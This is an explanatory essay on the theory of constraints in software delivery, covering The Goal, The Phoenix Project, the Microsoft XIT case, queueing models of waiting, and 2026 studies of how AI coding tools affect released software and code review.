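# The theory of constraints in software delivery: The Phoenix Project and AI-assisted coding

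## Goldratt's theory and its first trial in software

The theory of constraints is a management theory that one step limits the output of a whole system, so speeding up any other step gains little. Eliyahu Goldratt, an Israeli physicist, developed it for factories starting in the late 1970s. It entered software in the 2000s through Kanban, a method that shows work on a board and limits how much can be in progress at each step. The theory reached a wider audience through *The Phoenix Project* (2013), a novel about a company with a failing IT department.

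AI tools can write code several times faster than a person, but the companies that have adopted them do not release finished software several times faster. Engineers and managers now use Goldratt's theory to explain the difference, arguing that writing code was not the step holding everything else up. Whether that explanation is a good one depends partly on how well a theory about machine shops applies to office work.

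### The theory in *The Goal*

Goldratt came to management through a neighbour who ran a plant making chicken coops and wanted help with scheduling. *The evolution of a management philosophy* (Watson, Blackstone and Gardiner, 2007) reports that Goldratt wrote a program that soon tripled the plant's output, then turned it into a commercial product. Its schedules left some machines idle, but most American plants judged workers by their individual efficiency, so workers ignored the schedules and made parts for stock to look busy. Goldratt and the writer Jeff Cox wrote the novel *The Goal* (1984) largely to discourage this practice. In it, a plant manager named Alex Rogo saves his factory with the help of awkward questions from a physicist named Jonah.

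Goldratt measures a factory by its throughput, inventory and operating expense. Throughput is the rate at which it makes money through sales, so a finished part in a warehouse adds nothing to it. A McGraw Hill textbook glossary gives his definition of inventory as the money the system has put into things it intends to sell, and of operating expense as the money it spends turning inventory into throughput. In software, throughput usually means the rate at which a team delivers finished, useful work, and the counterpart of inventory is work in progress, meaning work started but not yet delivered.

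Jonah defines a bottleneck as a resource that can do no more than the work arriving at it (quoted in LitCharts' *The Goal*). A constraint is whatever limits the whole system's output. It may be a machine, but Watson and colleagues also include weak demand (a market constraint) and company rules (a policy constraint).

For example, a small workshop makes shelves by sawing, drilling and painting. The saw can handle 10 shelves a day, the drill 4 and the paint booth 8, and there are always more orders than the saw can take. The workshop delivers 4 shelves a day, while 6 more a day pile up in front of the drill. If the owner doubles the saw's capacity to 20 shelves a day, the workshop still delivers 4, but the pile grows by 16 a day. After twenty working days, the pile holds 320 shelves instead of 120, and a shelf joining the back will wait 80 days for the drill instead of 30. The owner has also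 paid for the wood in 200 extra half-made shelves.

The saw and the drill are both bottlenecks, since more work reaches each than it can do, but only the drill is the constraint. A second drill would raise output to 8. A third would add nothing, because the paint booth would then be the limit. If orders fell to 3 a day, the workshop would have no bottleneck and demand would be its constraint.

Goldratt's rule for managers was that "an hour saved at a non-bottleneck is just a mirage." The explanation of the AI puzzle depends on this rule, but its wording needs care because the rule also applies to bottlenecks that are not the constraint. The saw in the workshop is one such bottleneck, so an hour saved there is also a mirage.

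The theory includes a procedure called the five focusing steps. Pretorius reproduces them from the 1992 edition of the novel and explains each one in *Introducing in-between decision points to TOC's five focusing steps*. Applied to the workshop, the steps are as follows.

1. Identify the constraint, which is the drill.
2. Exploit it, meaning get the most out of it as it stands. Somebody keeps the drill running through lunch and checks the boards beforehand, so that it never spends time on a faulty one.
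3. Subordinate everything else to it. The saw cuts only what the drill can use, even if the person at the saw then stands idle.
4. Elevate it, meaning add capacity. The owner buys a second drill.
5. If the constraint has moved, start again, and do not let old habits become the next constraint.

Buying the drill comes late in the list because managers tend to spend money on a constraint straight away, and so pay for capacity they already had but were wasting. Pretorius also finds that the procedure has a gap when the constraint is a policy. Nobody can make the best use of a harmful rule or arrange the rest of the company around it, so the company has to find the rule and replace it.

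Drum-buffer-rope is the scheduling method that follows from the steps. The drum is the constraint, which sets the pace for everyone else. The buffer is a small stock of work kept in front of the constraint so that problems upstream don't leave it idle. The rope is a signal that releases new material into the plant only as fast as the constraint uses it. In the workshop, the owner would release 4 boards a day and keep perhaps 8 sawn shelves, or two days' work, in front of the drill. Output stays at 4 a day, the pile stops growing, and the drill can keep working if the saw breaks down for a day.

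Watson and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, cite tests in which plants run this way produced more, with less inventory and shorter delays, than plants using rival systems. They also report that in 2003 fewer than 5% of American manufacturing plants used the theory to guide their improvement work.

### The path of a code change

In software the steps are harder to see. Suppose a payroll clerk asks for overtime to appear on its own line of the payslip. The request joins a backlog, a ranked list of work waiting to start. Before anyone can write code, someone has to settle the requirements, which define exactly what the software should do, including which hours count as overtime and whether old payslips change too. A developer then copies the program's main code and writes the change. AI tools speed up this step most directly. A coding assistant suggests code while the developer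 writes, and a coding agent carries out the whole programming task.

When the code seems to work, the developer opens a pull request, which is a set of changes submitted for others to check before it joins the main code. In continuous integration, servers automatically build the program with the change and run the tests. In code review, someone other than the author, or an AI tool, reads the change. The developer may have to revise the work after either check, sometimes more than once. After approval, the change joins the main code, but it reaches the clerk only when the team releases a new version, which may happen within the hour or months later. Microsoft (2016) wrote that its IT department aimed to release every day because six months for an update was no longer acceptable.

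Until the release, the overtime line is work in progress. It can wait in the backlog, in the queue for review, or behind other changes in a coming release without anyone in the office seeing it. David Anderson, the engineer who brought Kanban into software, made this point in an interview, Business901's *Kanban Lessons from Anderson*. An office has no heap of parts to show where work is waiting, and asking who is busy does not help because everyone is. A Kanban board makes the waiting visible by representing each piece of work as a card, so that cards pile up in one column as parts do in front of the drill.

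### The Microsoft XIT team, 2004–05

Anderson published a book in 2003 that applied Goldratt's theory to software. He got a chance to test it at Microsoft, where Dragos Dumitriu took over a maintenance team called XIT Sustained Engineering in September 2004. The two men described the result in a paper the following year, and others have retold it many times. Gene Kim, a co-author of *The Phoenix Project*, summarises the paper in *Kanbans and DevOps* (2014). Tiago Forte tells the story in a course on the theory for his company, Forte Labs. Kanban University, which certifies Kanban teachers, published its own version in 2023. BestHub's *Applying Theory of Constraints to Improve Microsoft XIT Maintenance Team Performance* gives a short summary.

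The team maintained more than 80 applications that Microsoft's staff used, including payroll. It had three developers and three testers in Hyderabad, thirteen hours ahead of its customers in Seattle. About 85 change requests arrived each quarter, and in its worst quarter the team finished 17. More than 80 requests were waiting. The average lead time, from request to delivery, was about five months. Kim writes that developers estimated every task at about 20 days and that nobody could account for the other 135 days.

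To find out where those days went, Dumitriu added a field to the tracking system to mark work that was waiting for someone. He found that requests spent 70% of their time in a queue. In the terms of the five steps, the developers were the constraint. A typical request took two days of development for each day of testing, yet the team had as many testers as developers.

The team's promise to estimate each new request within 48 hours was making the problem worse. Each estimate took four hours from a developer and four from a tester, who dropped other work to produce it. The team never completed about half of the requests it estimated, and others waited so long that it had to estimate them again. Forte Labs says estimating took up to 40% of the team's capacity. That looks high, because one eight-hour estimate a day is about a sixth of the working time of six people, so the figure must also cover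 repeat estimates and interruptions. Kim reports that dropping the estimates raised the productivity of developers and testers by 30%, which implies that estimating had taken nearer to a quarter of their time.

According to Forte Labs, Dumitriu first set up a buffer of eight places in front of the developers, and new requests had to wait outside until a place came free. This was subordination, because work now entered at the developers' pace. Customers who had fought every month over the ranking of the whole backlog now only had to agree on what should fill the free places. Next, the team stopped estimating and assumed that each request would take five days. This was exploitation, because it gave the developers back the time they had spent on estimates, and it also removed a policy constraint of the kind Pretorius describes. Then one tester became a developer at no extra cost, which changed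 the team from three developers and three testers to four developers and two testers. Finally, the company hired more people. Both of these last two changes elevated the constraint.

Kim and Kanban University both list ending the estimates first among the changes. Kim adds that project managers took over some of the developers' other duties, which freed a further 20% of developer capacity. Customers got a promise of delivery within 25 days instead of estimates. To persuade the people affected, the managers visited them one by one and assured them that the new arrangement did not threaten their jobs.

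The retellings agree on the direction of the results and differ on the size.

| Account | Lead time before | Lead time after | Gain in output | Delivered on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forte Labs | five months | two weeks | 155% | over 90% |
| Kim | 155 days | 22 days | no figure | no figure |
| Kanban University | 5.5 months | 12 days | 230% | 98% |
| BestHub | five months | 12–14 working days | 155% | over 90% |

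The usually quoted gain of 155% does not fit the other figures. Forte Labs and BestHub both report that output rose from 17 requests a quarter to 56, a gain of 229%. The lower figure may allow for the growth of the team, which had five developers and three testers by the end. Output per head had risen by about 147%. BestHub says the improvement took no extra resources, but going from three developers to five would by itself have raised output from 17 requests a quarter to about 28.

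The lead time is easier to believe because simple arithmetic reproduces it. According to BestHub, the rope limited work in progress to about 12 items. A team that finishes 56 items in a quarter of 65 working days finishes 12 in about 14 working days, so a request would take a little under three calendar weeks to complete after entering the system. That agrees with the 12–14 working days in BestHub and is close to the 22 days in Kim, while the "two weeks" in Forte Labs is somewhat short. Requests not yet admitted to the system waited longer, though fewer than ten remained by then. Demand was becoming the constraint at that point, and the fifth step applied.

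The case is weak evidence for the theory. It covers one team, with no similar team left unchanged for comparison, and the people who describe it either ran the project or teach the method. The baseline was the team's worst quarter ever, so some recovery was likely whatever anyone did. The work had also recently moved to Hyderabad, and the new staff would have got faster as they learned the applications. Several changes came close together, so their separate effects can only be guessed. Still, it is fair to conclude that rules and queues, more than programming speed, accounted for most of the five months.

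The XIT case also fits the present argument about AI less neatly than its fame suggests, because the constraint there was development. Work took two days of development for every day of testing, and the team had equal numbers of developers and testers, so a tool that doubled the developers' speed would have roughly doubled the team's output. Any further increase in their speed would only have added to the work waiting to be tested.

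### Whether software has a single constraint

The 2005 paper called the XIT system drum-buffer-rope, while Kanban University calls it Microsoft's first Kanban programme. The change of name reflects a doubt about Goldratt that Anderson came to share. Donald Reinertsen, a writer on product development, recalls in his foreword to Anderson's book (*Geleitwort zu Kanban*, dpunkt.verlag) that he warned Anderson in 2003 against hunting for bottlenecks. He argued that people who put this first often solve the wrong problem, and that Toyota had done well by working in smaller batches and evening out the flow of work, not by looking for bottlenecks to widen. He also expected the bottleneck in office work to keep moving, because no two tasks are alike.

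Anderson saw it happen in 2007, when two of his managers argued in a meeting over which of their departments was the bottleneck. As he explains in the same book (German edition, dpunkt.verlag, 2023), each was right some of the time. Drum-buffer-rope limits the work between the entrance and one known constraint, whereas Kanban limits the work at every step, so it still works when the constraint moves. The idea had come to him in April 2005 in the gardens of the Imperial Palace in Tokyo, where attendants hand out free plastic cards at the gate and collect them at the exit. Once all the cards are out, nobody else can enter until someone leaves.

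John Cutler, who writes about product development as cutlefish, takes the doubt further. In *TBM 427* (2026) he complains about slides that show AI having "moved the bottleneck" along a twenty-year-old diagram of software development. He argues that product work consists of noticing, deciding, learning and agreeing as well as making, and that its constraints are spread out and affect one another, so there is no single bottleneck. He has known start-ups with the best engineers money could buy that still got in their own way, for no single reason. He adds that if coding had been a company's only constraint, AI has now removed the same constraint for its competitors.

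Cutler gives much of the reply himself. He grants that serious students of the theory never pictured a company as a production line with one bottleneck to follow from place to place, and that Goldratt's later work was often about policies, habits of mind and coordination. The estimates at XIT were a constraint of that kind. Anderson had asked, while writing his first book, why the constraint should be in the same place for every team. Cutler's own view is also hard to test, because it is unclear what observation would count against the claim that constraints are everywhere and always shifting.

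The shop-floor argument applies wherever a later step receives more work than it can handle, even if the steps don't form a fixed line. If the overloaded step changes from week to week, faster coding should help in weeks when the developers are behind and add to the backlog in weeks when the reviewers are. Part of the gain would then reach the user. Researchers can measure this share, the pass-through. Under the strict shop-floor version of the theory, it should be close to zero wherever coding is not the constraint. Under the version with a moving constraint, it should fall between zero and the full gain.

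## The Phoenix Project: its argument and its model of waiting

Gene Kim, Kevin Behr and George Spafford published *The Phoenix Project* in January 2013. Kim had founded a security software company, Behr consulted for IT departments, and Spafford became an analyst at the research firm Gartner. Kim and Spafford had taken a university course in Goldratt's theory, and Kim writes in O'Reilly's *Further Reading* that he trained as a "Jonah", a title borrowed from the physicist in *The Goal*.

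*The Phoenix Project* openly copies *The Goal*. Kim (2023), in *The Making Of The Phoenix Project*, recalls Goldratt's remark that his novel gave no hint of a solution before page 170. Kim and his two co-authors took this literally and spent their own first 170 pages on a company in trouble. Kim divides the rest of *The Goal* into five breakthroughs and the rest of *The Phoenix Project* into eight. Both heroes have ninety days to save their jobs, and each gets help from an eccentric adviser who would rather ask questions than answer them.

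They chose fiction because Kim believes that stories persuade people better than arguments, especially when listeners don't yet see the problem or when the solution goes against common sense. Plant managers had written to Goldratt that he must have been hiding in their factory, and Kim wanted IT managers to react the same way.

### Brent and the project freeze

*The Phoenix Project* (Kim, Behr and Spafford, 2018) is set at Parts Unlimited, a company that makes and sells car parts. The company's future depends on Phoenix, a new system to link its shops and website, but the project is years late. Bill Palmer reluctantly takes charge of IT operations, the department that runs the company's software and puts new versions into use. Within days his managers count at least 105 projects for about 150 people and estimate that repairs take up three-quarters of staff time. Much of the important work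 needs one engineer, Brent Geller, because hardly anyone else understands how the company's programs fit together.

Brent is the constraint, and one of Bill's managers has already tried to elevate it. He cut other posts to hire four engineers as experienced as Brent. Half of them left within a year, and Brent spent so much time training the new hires that the manager thinks Brent fell further behind.

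Erik Reid, a prospective board member, takes Bill to one of the company's factories. He describes a supervisor there who used to start a new job whenever his station was free, without considering the nineteen stations after it. Half-made parts piled up around the bottleneck, a heat-treatment oven, until nobody could see it. Bill objects that IT is not like a factory. Erik replies that Bill must find his equivalent of that supervisor's desk, the place where work enters the system, and release work only as fast as the constraint can process it.

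Three days later Bill asks for six more people, and the chief executive turns him down. Bill's department eventually follows Erik's advice by freezing projects, which Kim calls the "subordinate" step. It also controls which requests reach Brent. This is subordination too, and it exploits the constraint by keeping trivial work away from him. Kim noticed only afterwards how closely this control resembled the coloured tags that mark parts heading for the bottleneck in *The Goal*. Finally, the department documents Brent's tasks so that others can do them, which saves his hours for work that only he can do.

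Brent works downstream of the developers, so faster coding would put more work in front of him. In this respect the novel fits the argument about AI better than the Microsoft XIT case, where development was the constraint. But the developers at Parts Unlimited are also late, and they put off nearly all of the testing to save time. Faster coding could therefore have reduced the number of faults that reached Brent, but only if the managers had used the time saved for testing rather than new features.

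The novel's value as evidence is that it can help readers recognise a mechanism. Kim counts Amazon reviews from readers who say they have met its characters at work among the best validations of the book. These reviews suggest that people like Brent exist in many companies, but they can't show how common the problem is, because readers who don't recognise their workplace in the book have less reason to post a review.

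The story also cannot show that the remedy works, since its authors chose both the constraint and the ending. Jez Humble, who later wrote a handbook with Kim, is full of praise for the book in Continuous Delivery's *Book Review* (2013), but he notes that few of Bill's experiments make matters worse, whereas real organisations learn a great deal from failed experiments. He also points out that Parts Unlimited accepts change only because it has come close to ruin, so a company in no such danger would find the same changes much harder to make.

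### The four types of work and the Three Ways

Erik tells Bill that he cannot control work until he knows what work is, and leaves him to discover its four types. The first is business projects, which an appendix to the first edition (Kim, Behr and Spafford, 2013) defines as the initiatives on the company's official list. The second is internal IT projects, such as building infrastructure and automating releases, which Parts Unlimited does not track in any central list. The third is changes, meaning alterations to running systems. When Bill asks his staff to write each planned change on a card, he gets 437 cards for one week. The fourth is unplanned work, mostly repairs, which displaces the other three.

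All four types of work compete for the same people, so a manager who counts only business projects will overestimate the team's spare capacity. A coding tool can speed up the programming in both kinds of project, but the code it produces adds to the changes and, where it is faulty, to the unplanned work.

Erik also teaches the Three Ways. In *The Three Ways*, Kim (2012) presents them as the principles behind all of DevOps, a set of practices that join the people who write software with those who run it, so that changes go live often and safely.

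- The First Way is flow. Managers should judge the whole system and not any one department, and nobody should pass a known defect to the next step.
- The Second Way is feedback. Developers should find out quickly when a change causes trouble later on.
- The Third Way is continual experimentation and learning, which includes both taking risks and practising until a skill is secure.

The short names came from a reader, Hunter (2013), who had worked in call centres and robot building. He sent Kim a summary in his own words, and Kim adopted its language for his talks and the next printing of the novel. The Three Ways have since become a common account of DevOps. For example, The Enterprisers Project's *What makes great DevOps teams tick* treats them as the fundamental practices of DevOps. They are so broad that almost any sensible practice fits one of them, which helps explain their popularity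 and makes them difficult to test.

According to *The DevOps Handbook* (Kim, Humble and colleagues, 2021), a company's constraint usually moves in a certain order as the company cuts the time it takes to release a change from months to minutes. At first, teams wait weeks for a computer set up for testing. Next, the release itself is too slow; one example has 1,300 manual steps and involves up to 300 engineers. Then testing holds things up, and after that the design of the software, when its parts depend on each other so heavily that every change needs permission from a series of committees. Once the company has dealt with all of these, the constraint is likely to be the developers or the people who decide what to build, which the *Handbook* describes as "where we want our constraint to be."

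This sequence implies that AI coding tools should raise output most in companies that have already automated their testing and releases, because coding is the constraint there. In a company that still tests by hand for six weeks before each release, the tools should mainly lengthen the queue for testing. The *Handbook* presents the sequence as a generalisation and doesn't report how many companies followed it.

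### How waiting grows with workload

The novel contains one graph, which Erik uses to explain why Brent's half-hour jobs take weeks. It shows waiting time as the percentage of time a person is busy divided by the percentage of time they are idle. If someone is busy half the time, the wait is one unit, which Bill calls an hour. If they are busy 90% of the time, the wait is nine hours. Bill's half-hour task passes through seven people who are each 90% busy, so it spends 63 hours in queues. Kim calculates that the work itself makes up 0.16% of the total time. The correct figure is about 0.8%, so waiting still takes up nearly all of it.

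Kim also admits that he doesn't know how to derive the graph. In fact it follows from the simplest model in queueing theory, known as M/M/1, which makes these assumptions:

- One person does the jobs, in the order in which they arrive.
- Jobs arrive at random, regardless of how long the queue already is.
- Job lengths vary at random, with many short jobs and a few very long ones (an exponential distribution).
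- On average, less work arrives than the person can do, and this has gone on long enough for the averages to settle.

Let S be the average length of a job, W the average wait before a job starts, and N the average number of jobs present, including the one in progress. With job lengths of this kind, a job already under way has on average as long left to run as a fresh one. A new arrival therefore waits for N jobs of average length S:

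W = N × S

A general rule called Little's law says that the average number of jobs present equals the rate at which they arrive, λ, times the average time each one spends there. That time is the wait plus the job itself:

N = λ × (W + S)

Putting the second equation into the first gives W = λS × (W + S). The quantity λS is the amount of work arriving per day as a share of the day, which is the share of time the person is busy. If we write it as ρ and solve for W, we get the formula in the novel, multiplied by the length of a job:

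W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Bill's hour is therefore the average length of a job at each desk. The ratio of busy to idle time equals N, the average number of jobs present, so Kim was close when he guessed that the graph really showed the length of the queue. He also supposed that the graph assumes every task takes the same time, but equal task times would halve the wait. The queue forms because the work is irregular; if tasks of equal length also arrived at equal intervals, nobody would wait until the person ran out of capacity.

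Now suppose that a reviewer can handle 10 pull requests a day, so that each takes a tenth of a day on average.

| Pull requests arriving per day | Share of time busy | Average wait for review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.1 days |
| 8 | 80% | 0.4 days |
| 9 | 90% | 0.9 days |
| 9.6 | 96% | 2.4 days |
| 9.9 | 99% | 9.9 days |

If the developers start using an AI tool and send 9.6 pull requests a day instead of 8, the reviewer has 20% more work and each pull request waits six times as long. The average queue grows from about 3 pull requests to 23. The queue would take months to settle at that length, so a trial lasting a few weeks would miss much of the delay.

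The simple bottleneck account leaves out waiting time. A reviewer who receives 9.6 pull requests a day and can handle 10 is not a bottleneck by Jonah's definition. The whole increase in output gets through, a pass-through of 100%, but the user may still be worse off. If the AI tool cuts the time to write a change from two days to one, but review time, including the wait, rises from half a day to 2.5 days, the total rises from 2.5 days to 3.5. Researchers will then conclude that the tool helped if they count finished changes, but that it did harm if they time each one.

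The load can also grow without any extra changes. If one in five of the original 8 pull requests comes back for a second full review, the reviewer again has 9.6 reviews a day to do. If instead each review takes 20% longer because the code is longer or less familiar, the wait rises to 2.9 days. Tools that produce code quickly but leave more for the reviewer to check could therefore slow a team down even if it attempts no more work.

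Real code reviews differ somewhat from the model. If two reviewers shared a queue with twice the work, the waits would fall to about 0.2 and 1.2 days, though the second would still be more than six times the first. Reviewers can also put off their own coding or read less carefully when the queue is long, and developers waiting for a review may hold back new work. These habits flatten the curve, so the formula is a better guide to the curve's shape than to a particular team's delays, which have to come from company records. The formula doesn't strictly apply to Brent either, because Kim describes him as busy 100% of the time or more. At that level it gives no finite wait, and the queue keeps growing, like the pile in front of the drill in the shelf workshop.

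### Old rules and AI coding

Goldratt later asked why companies often gain so little from new technology. Hired Thought's *The Four Questions* lists the questions he told managers to ask: what is the power of the technology, what limitation does it diminish, which rules helped people live with that limitation, and which rules should they use now? He had worked the same idea into a novel about a seller of business software, which Vinson (2008) discusses in *Necessary But Not Sufficient, 2nd pass*. MoldMaking Technology's *Four Questions to Ask Before Your Next Technology Purchase* explains that people build up rules around a limitation long before a technology removes it, and if they keep those rules, they continue to act as though the limitation were still there.

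Kim (2018), in *Beyond The Phoenix Project*, applies this to the approval of software changes. In the novel, for example, a five-minute change at Parts Unlimited needs a form that takes twenty minutes to fill in, and approval can take three weeks, so engineers mark every request as urgent or skip the process. Bill's team can't discuss 437 changes in a weekly meeting, so it gives full scrutiny to the nearly fifty riskiest and approves routine changes in advance. For those in between, the proposer must first get agreement from everyone the change might affect.

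AI coding tools address the limitation that code took a long time to write. Companies adapted to this limitation by rationing developers' time, for instance through long planning rounds, and by having a colleague read every change, which was practical while changes came slowly. By Goldratt's reasoning, a company that keeps these rules will get little from the tools.

Kim is enthusiastic about AI, although some people cite *The Phoenix Project* to lower expectations of it. In September 2024 he and Steve Yegge, a programmer and writer, used AI to write a program in 47 minutes that Kim had wanted for years. They later wrote *Vibe Coding* (2025), named after the practice of describing a program to an AI and letting it write the code. In an interview about the book, Tech Lead Journal's *Vibe Coding Solved What I Couldn't in 13 YEARS*, Kim compares the change in the developer's job to a line cook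 becoming a head chef, who delegates and designs. He adds that feedback must become a hundred times faster. This extends the Second Way and agrees with the queueing model, in which faster coding helps little if the checks don't speed up too.

Kim (2026), in *Opening Remarks Day 1*, told a conference that AI coding would reshape technology organisations a hundred times more than DevOps had. His evidence was a few reports from managers. One at the travel company Travelopia said two people might now do the work of a team of eight. Tapabrata Pal, an executive at the investment firm Fidelity, wanted a program to show which of the firm's 20,000 applications contained a certain component. His team said building it would take eight months and two new hires. Pal wrote it with AI in five days, and it went into use in September 2025.

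The Fidelity story compares an estimate with a result, and the two cover different things. The eight-month estimate presumably included recruitment and the team's other commitments, which Pal avoided by doing the job himself. Some of the time saved may therefore have come from skipping the queue, as at XIT, rather than from faster coding. When Pal asked who would help maintain the program, only the most junior engineer volunteered. Kim also has a stake in the subject, since he sells books about it and runs the conference.

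Even so, Kim did not promise in his talk that the tools would bring benefits by themselves. He passed on one technology chief's opinion that every process companies now have is inadequate. He also said he didn't know what code review should look like, or how a company will prove to its auditors that a human has looked at all 8,000 lines of a change. Goldratt would have recognised these as questions about rules.

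## What company and repository records show about AI coding tools

Two large studies from 2026 measure how much of the extra code from AI tools ends up as finished software. One tracks individual developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and the other tracks companies before and after they adopted the tools. In both, the amount of code rose a good deal and finished software rose by less. That finished software rose at all suggests that coding had been holding back at least some of the work.

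### Developers on GitHub

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers who adopted one of three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete coding assistants, supervised coding agents or autonomous coding agents. A supervised agent edits files and runs tests while the developer watches, whereas an autonomous agent works alone and submits a pull request.

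They matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool and who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. Going back a year reduced the risk that the comparison group included undetected AI users. The table shows the rise in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of code changes, and a release is a numbered version packaged for users.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
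|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not applicable |

The last column counts only what the agent itself wrote, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output. These agents cannot publish a release.

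The study's headline figures, a rise of about 180% in commits and 30% in releases, come from adding up each row. These totals combine people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with others who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers achieved them. The percentages also give every developer equal weight, and the least active gained the most. Among users of supervised agents, commits rose by 217% for the least active quarter and by 62% for the most active quarter, who made about three-quarters of all the commits. Weighting each quarter by its output reduces the rise in commits from 109% to about 70%.

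Developers often take up a new tool just as they begin a busy spell, which could make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues therefore ran the same comparison on two products without AI. Commits showed no lasting rise among subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, but rose 23% among new users of Docker, a tool for packaging programs. Even if the busy spell explained all 23%, most of the 109% would remain. Early users of Claude Code, a supervised agent from Anthropic, also became more productive when Anthropic released a better model in November 2025, which is hard to explain by a busy spell months earlier.

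Most of the gain in lines of code disappears before code review. With supervised agents, lines of code rose more than eightfold, but developers opened only 65% more pull requests. With autocomplete, almost all of the gain in pull requests reached releases. The study is therefore stronger evidence that typing is a small part of a developer's own work than that code gets stuck in review. Agents also tend to write longer code than the job needs, so some of the extra lines may be padding.

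The figure for releases is the least certain. For each week, Demirer and colleagues counted the projects a developer had recently worked on that published at least one release. The count doesn't rise if a project goes from one release a week to five, or if a release contains twice as many improvements. But developers with agents worked on more projects, which would raise the count even if no project released more often. Only about 12% of the agent users had any releases in the weeks before adoption to compare with. The count rose by 29% for Claude Code users but barely changed for users of GitHub's supervised agent and of OpenAI's Codex.

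### How strongly the steps depend on each other

Demirer and colleagues describe software production as a chain in which each stage combines human effort with the previous stage's output. Lines of code become files, files become commits, and so on up to releases. How much of a gain carries through each stage depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, extra code adds nothing without extra human effort, and as the elasticity rises, extra code adds more on its own.

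Suppose an AI tool multiplies the output of one stage by A, while human effort at the next stage stays the same. The output of the next stage is then multiplied by G:

G = (w × A^r + 1 − w)^(1/r)

Here w is the weight of the earlier stage's output relative to human effort, and r equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes r equal to −3.

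For example, if code and human effort have equal weight (w = 0.5) and the tool doubles the code, the bracket comes to 0.5 × 2⁻³ + 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.5625. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.21, so the next stage produces 21% more. With unlimited code, the first term falls to zero and the result is 1.26, so the next stage can never produce more than 26% extra.

| Assumption | Gain if code doubles | Gain from unlimited code |
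|---|---|---|
| Strict single constraint, outside coding | 0% | 0% |
| Elasticity 0.25, equal weights | 21% | 26% |
| Elasticity 0.25, weight of 0.75 on code | 43% | 59% |
| Elasticity 1, equal weights | 41% | no limit |

A weight of 0.75 best fits the autocomplete figures. With that weight, each stage passes on more of an increase than in the illustration, but five stages separate lines of code from releases. Applying the formula five times to the 228% rise in lines gives a 9% rise in releases, close to the 10% that Demirer and colleagues measured. Unlimited code would also give about 9%, so if the model is right, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the gain in releases that faster typing alone could.

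Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice that ceiling. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the help agents also give with later stages, for example by documenting changes and picking out what a reviewer needs to know. They expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as tools take over more of these stages.

The estimate of 0.25 is rough because it comes from fitting two parameters to five data points for autocomplete. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, and they assume that developers don't shift their effort to the later stages when code becomes easier to write. The low value depends heavily on the first drop in the table, from 228% more lines to 51% more files. If part of the rise in lines was unnecessary code, the true elasticity is higher.

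Still, if the strict version of the theory held and the constraint were outside coding in every team, releases would not have risen at all. The figures could mean that the steps in the chain depend strongly on each other, or that coding is the strict constraint in some teams but not in others. If coding were the constraint in 21 teams out of 100, doubling their code might double their output while the other 79 gained nothing, and the average gain would again be 21%. An average over thousands of developers can't distinguish between these two explanations, so a manager still has to find out where the constraint is in a particular team.

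### New apps and their users

Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four online stores up to spring 2026, because a release has little value if nobody uses it. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google Play, which sells Android apps, the number recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000 after a long decline. The number of new products did not accelerate on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs.

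The number of new products rose, but their total use did not. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new products received in their first three months, and the totals stayed flat or fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%.

If the new apps were as good as the old ones, Goldratt would have called this a market constraint, because people have limited time to find and use apps. But the new apps may be worse, and Demirer and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. Their conclusion that users gained no better choice is too strong. If the number of new apps rises by half while the share reaching ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, as many new apps find an audience as before, and some may suit their users better. The stores also leave out software that companies write for their own use,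 such as Microsoft's payroll programs.

### Companies before and after adoption

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton followed code through review, which the GitHub study did not examine. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineers' work. The records cover code, calendars and Jira, a program in which teams list their tasks as "issues". Teams mark an issue as resolved once the work is in use, so resolved issues are a closer measure of throughput than lines of code.

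Because companies adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare the change in each company after adoption with the change over the same period in companies that had not yet adopted. They have revised the paper as more data arrived. Woodruff (2026) gives the results of the version dated 14 November in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, a newsletter article on software development.

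| Effect of adopting coding agents | August version | November version, from Woodruff |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | 30% | 44% |
| Pull requests | 23% | 35.7% |
| Resolved issues | no significant rise | 13.7%, borderline |

The August version ruled out a rise in resolved issues of more than 12%, slightly below the November estimate of 13.7%. The August limit was about half of the 23% rise in pull requests, and the November estimate is a little under 40% of the 35.7% rise. Both versions are therefore consistent with resolved issues rising moderately as pull requests increase, but only the November version gives some evidence that they rose at all. The five extra months may have mattered because the agents were improving quickly. Coding assistants, the older tools, had no clear effect on resolved issues in either version.

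In the August version, Chen and Stratton tested whether teams with AI take on larger tasks, which would make a count of issues understate their progress. They trained a program to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average prediction did not change after adoption. They also found no significant change in employment, so the small rise in output does not seem to result from companies cutting staff.

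### Why approval takes longer

Woodruff reports that the time from opening a pull request to approval rose by 56.1%. The wait for a reviewer grew by 59.9%, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Chen and Stratton call review the bottleneck.

More pull requests would lengthen the wait, as the queueing formula in *The Phoenix Project* predicts, but would not by themselves make each one harder to check. Chen and Stratton explain the added difficulty by arguing that AI also lowers the quality of the drafts that reach reviewers. Comments per change rose by 38.6%, and in the August version a larger share of changes needed revision. Developers may now be leaving reviewers to find mistakes they used to catch while writing.

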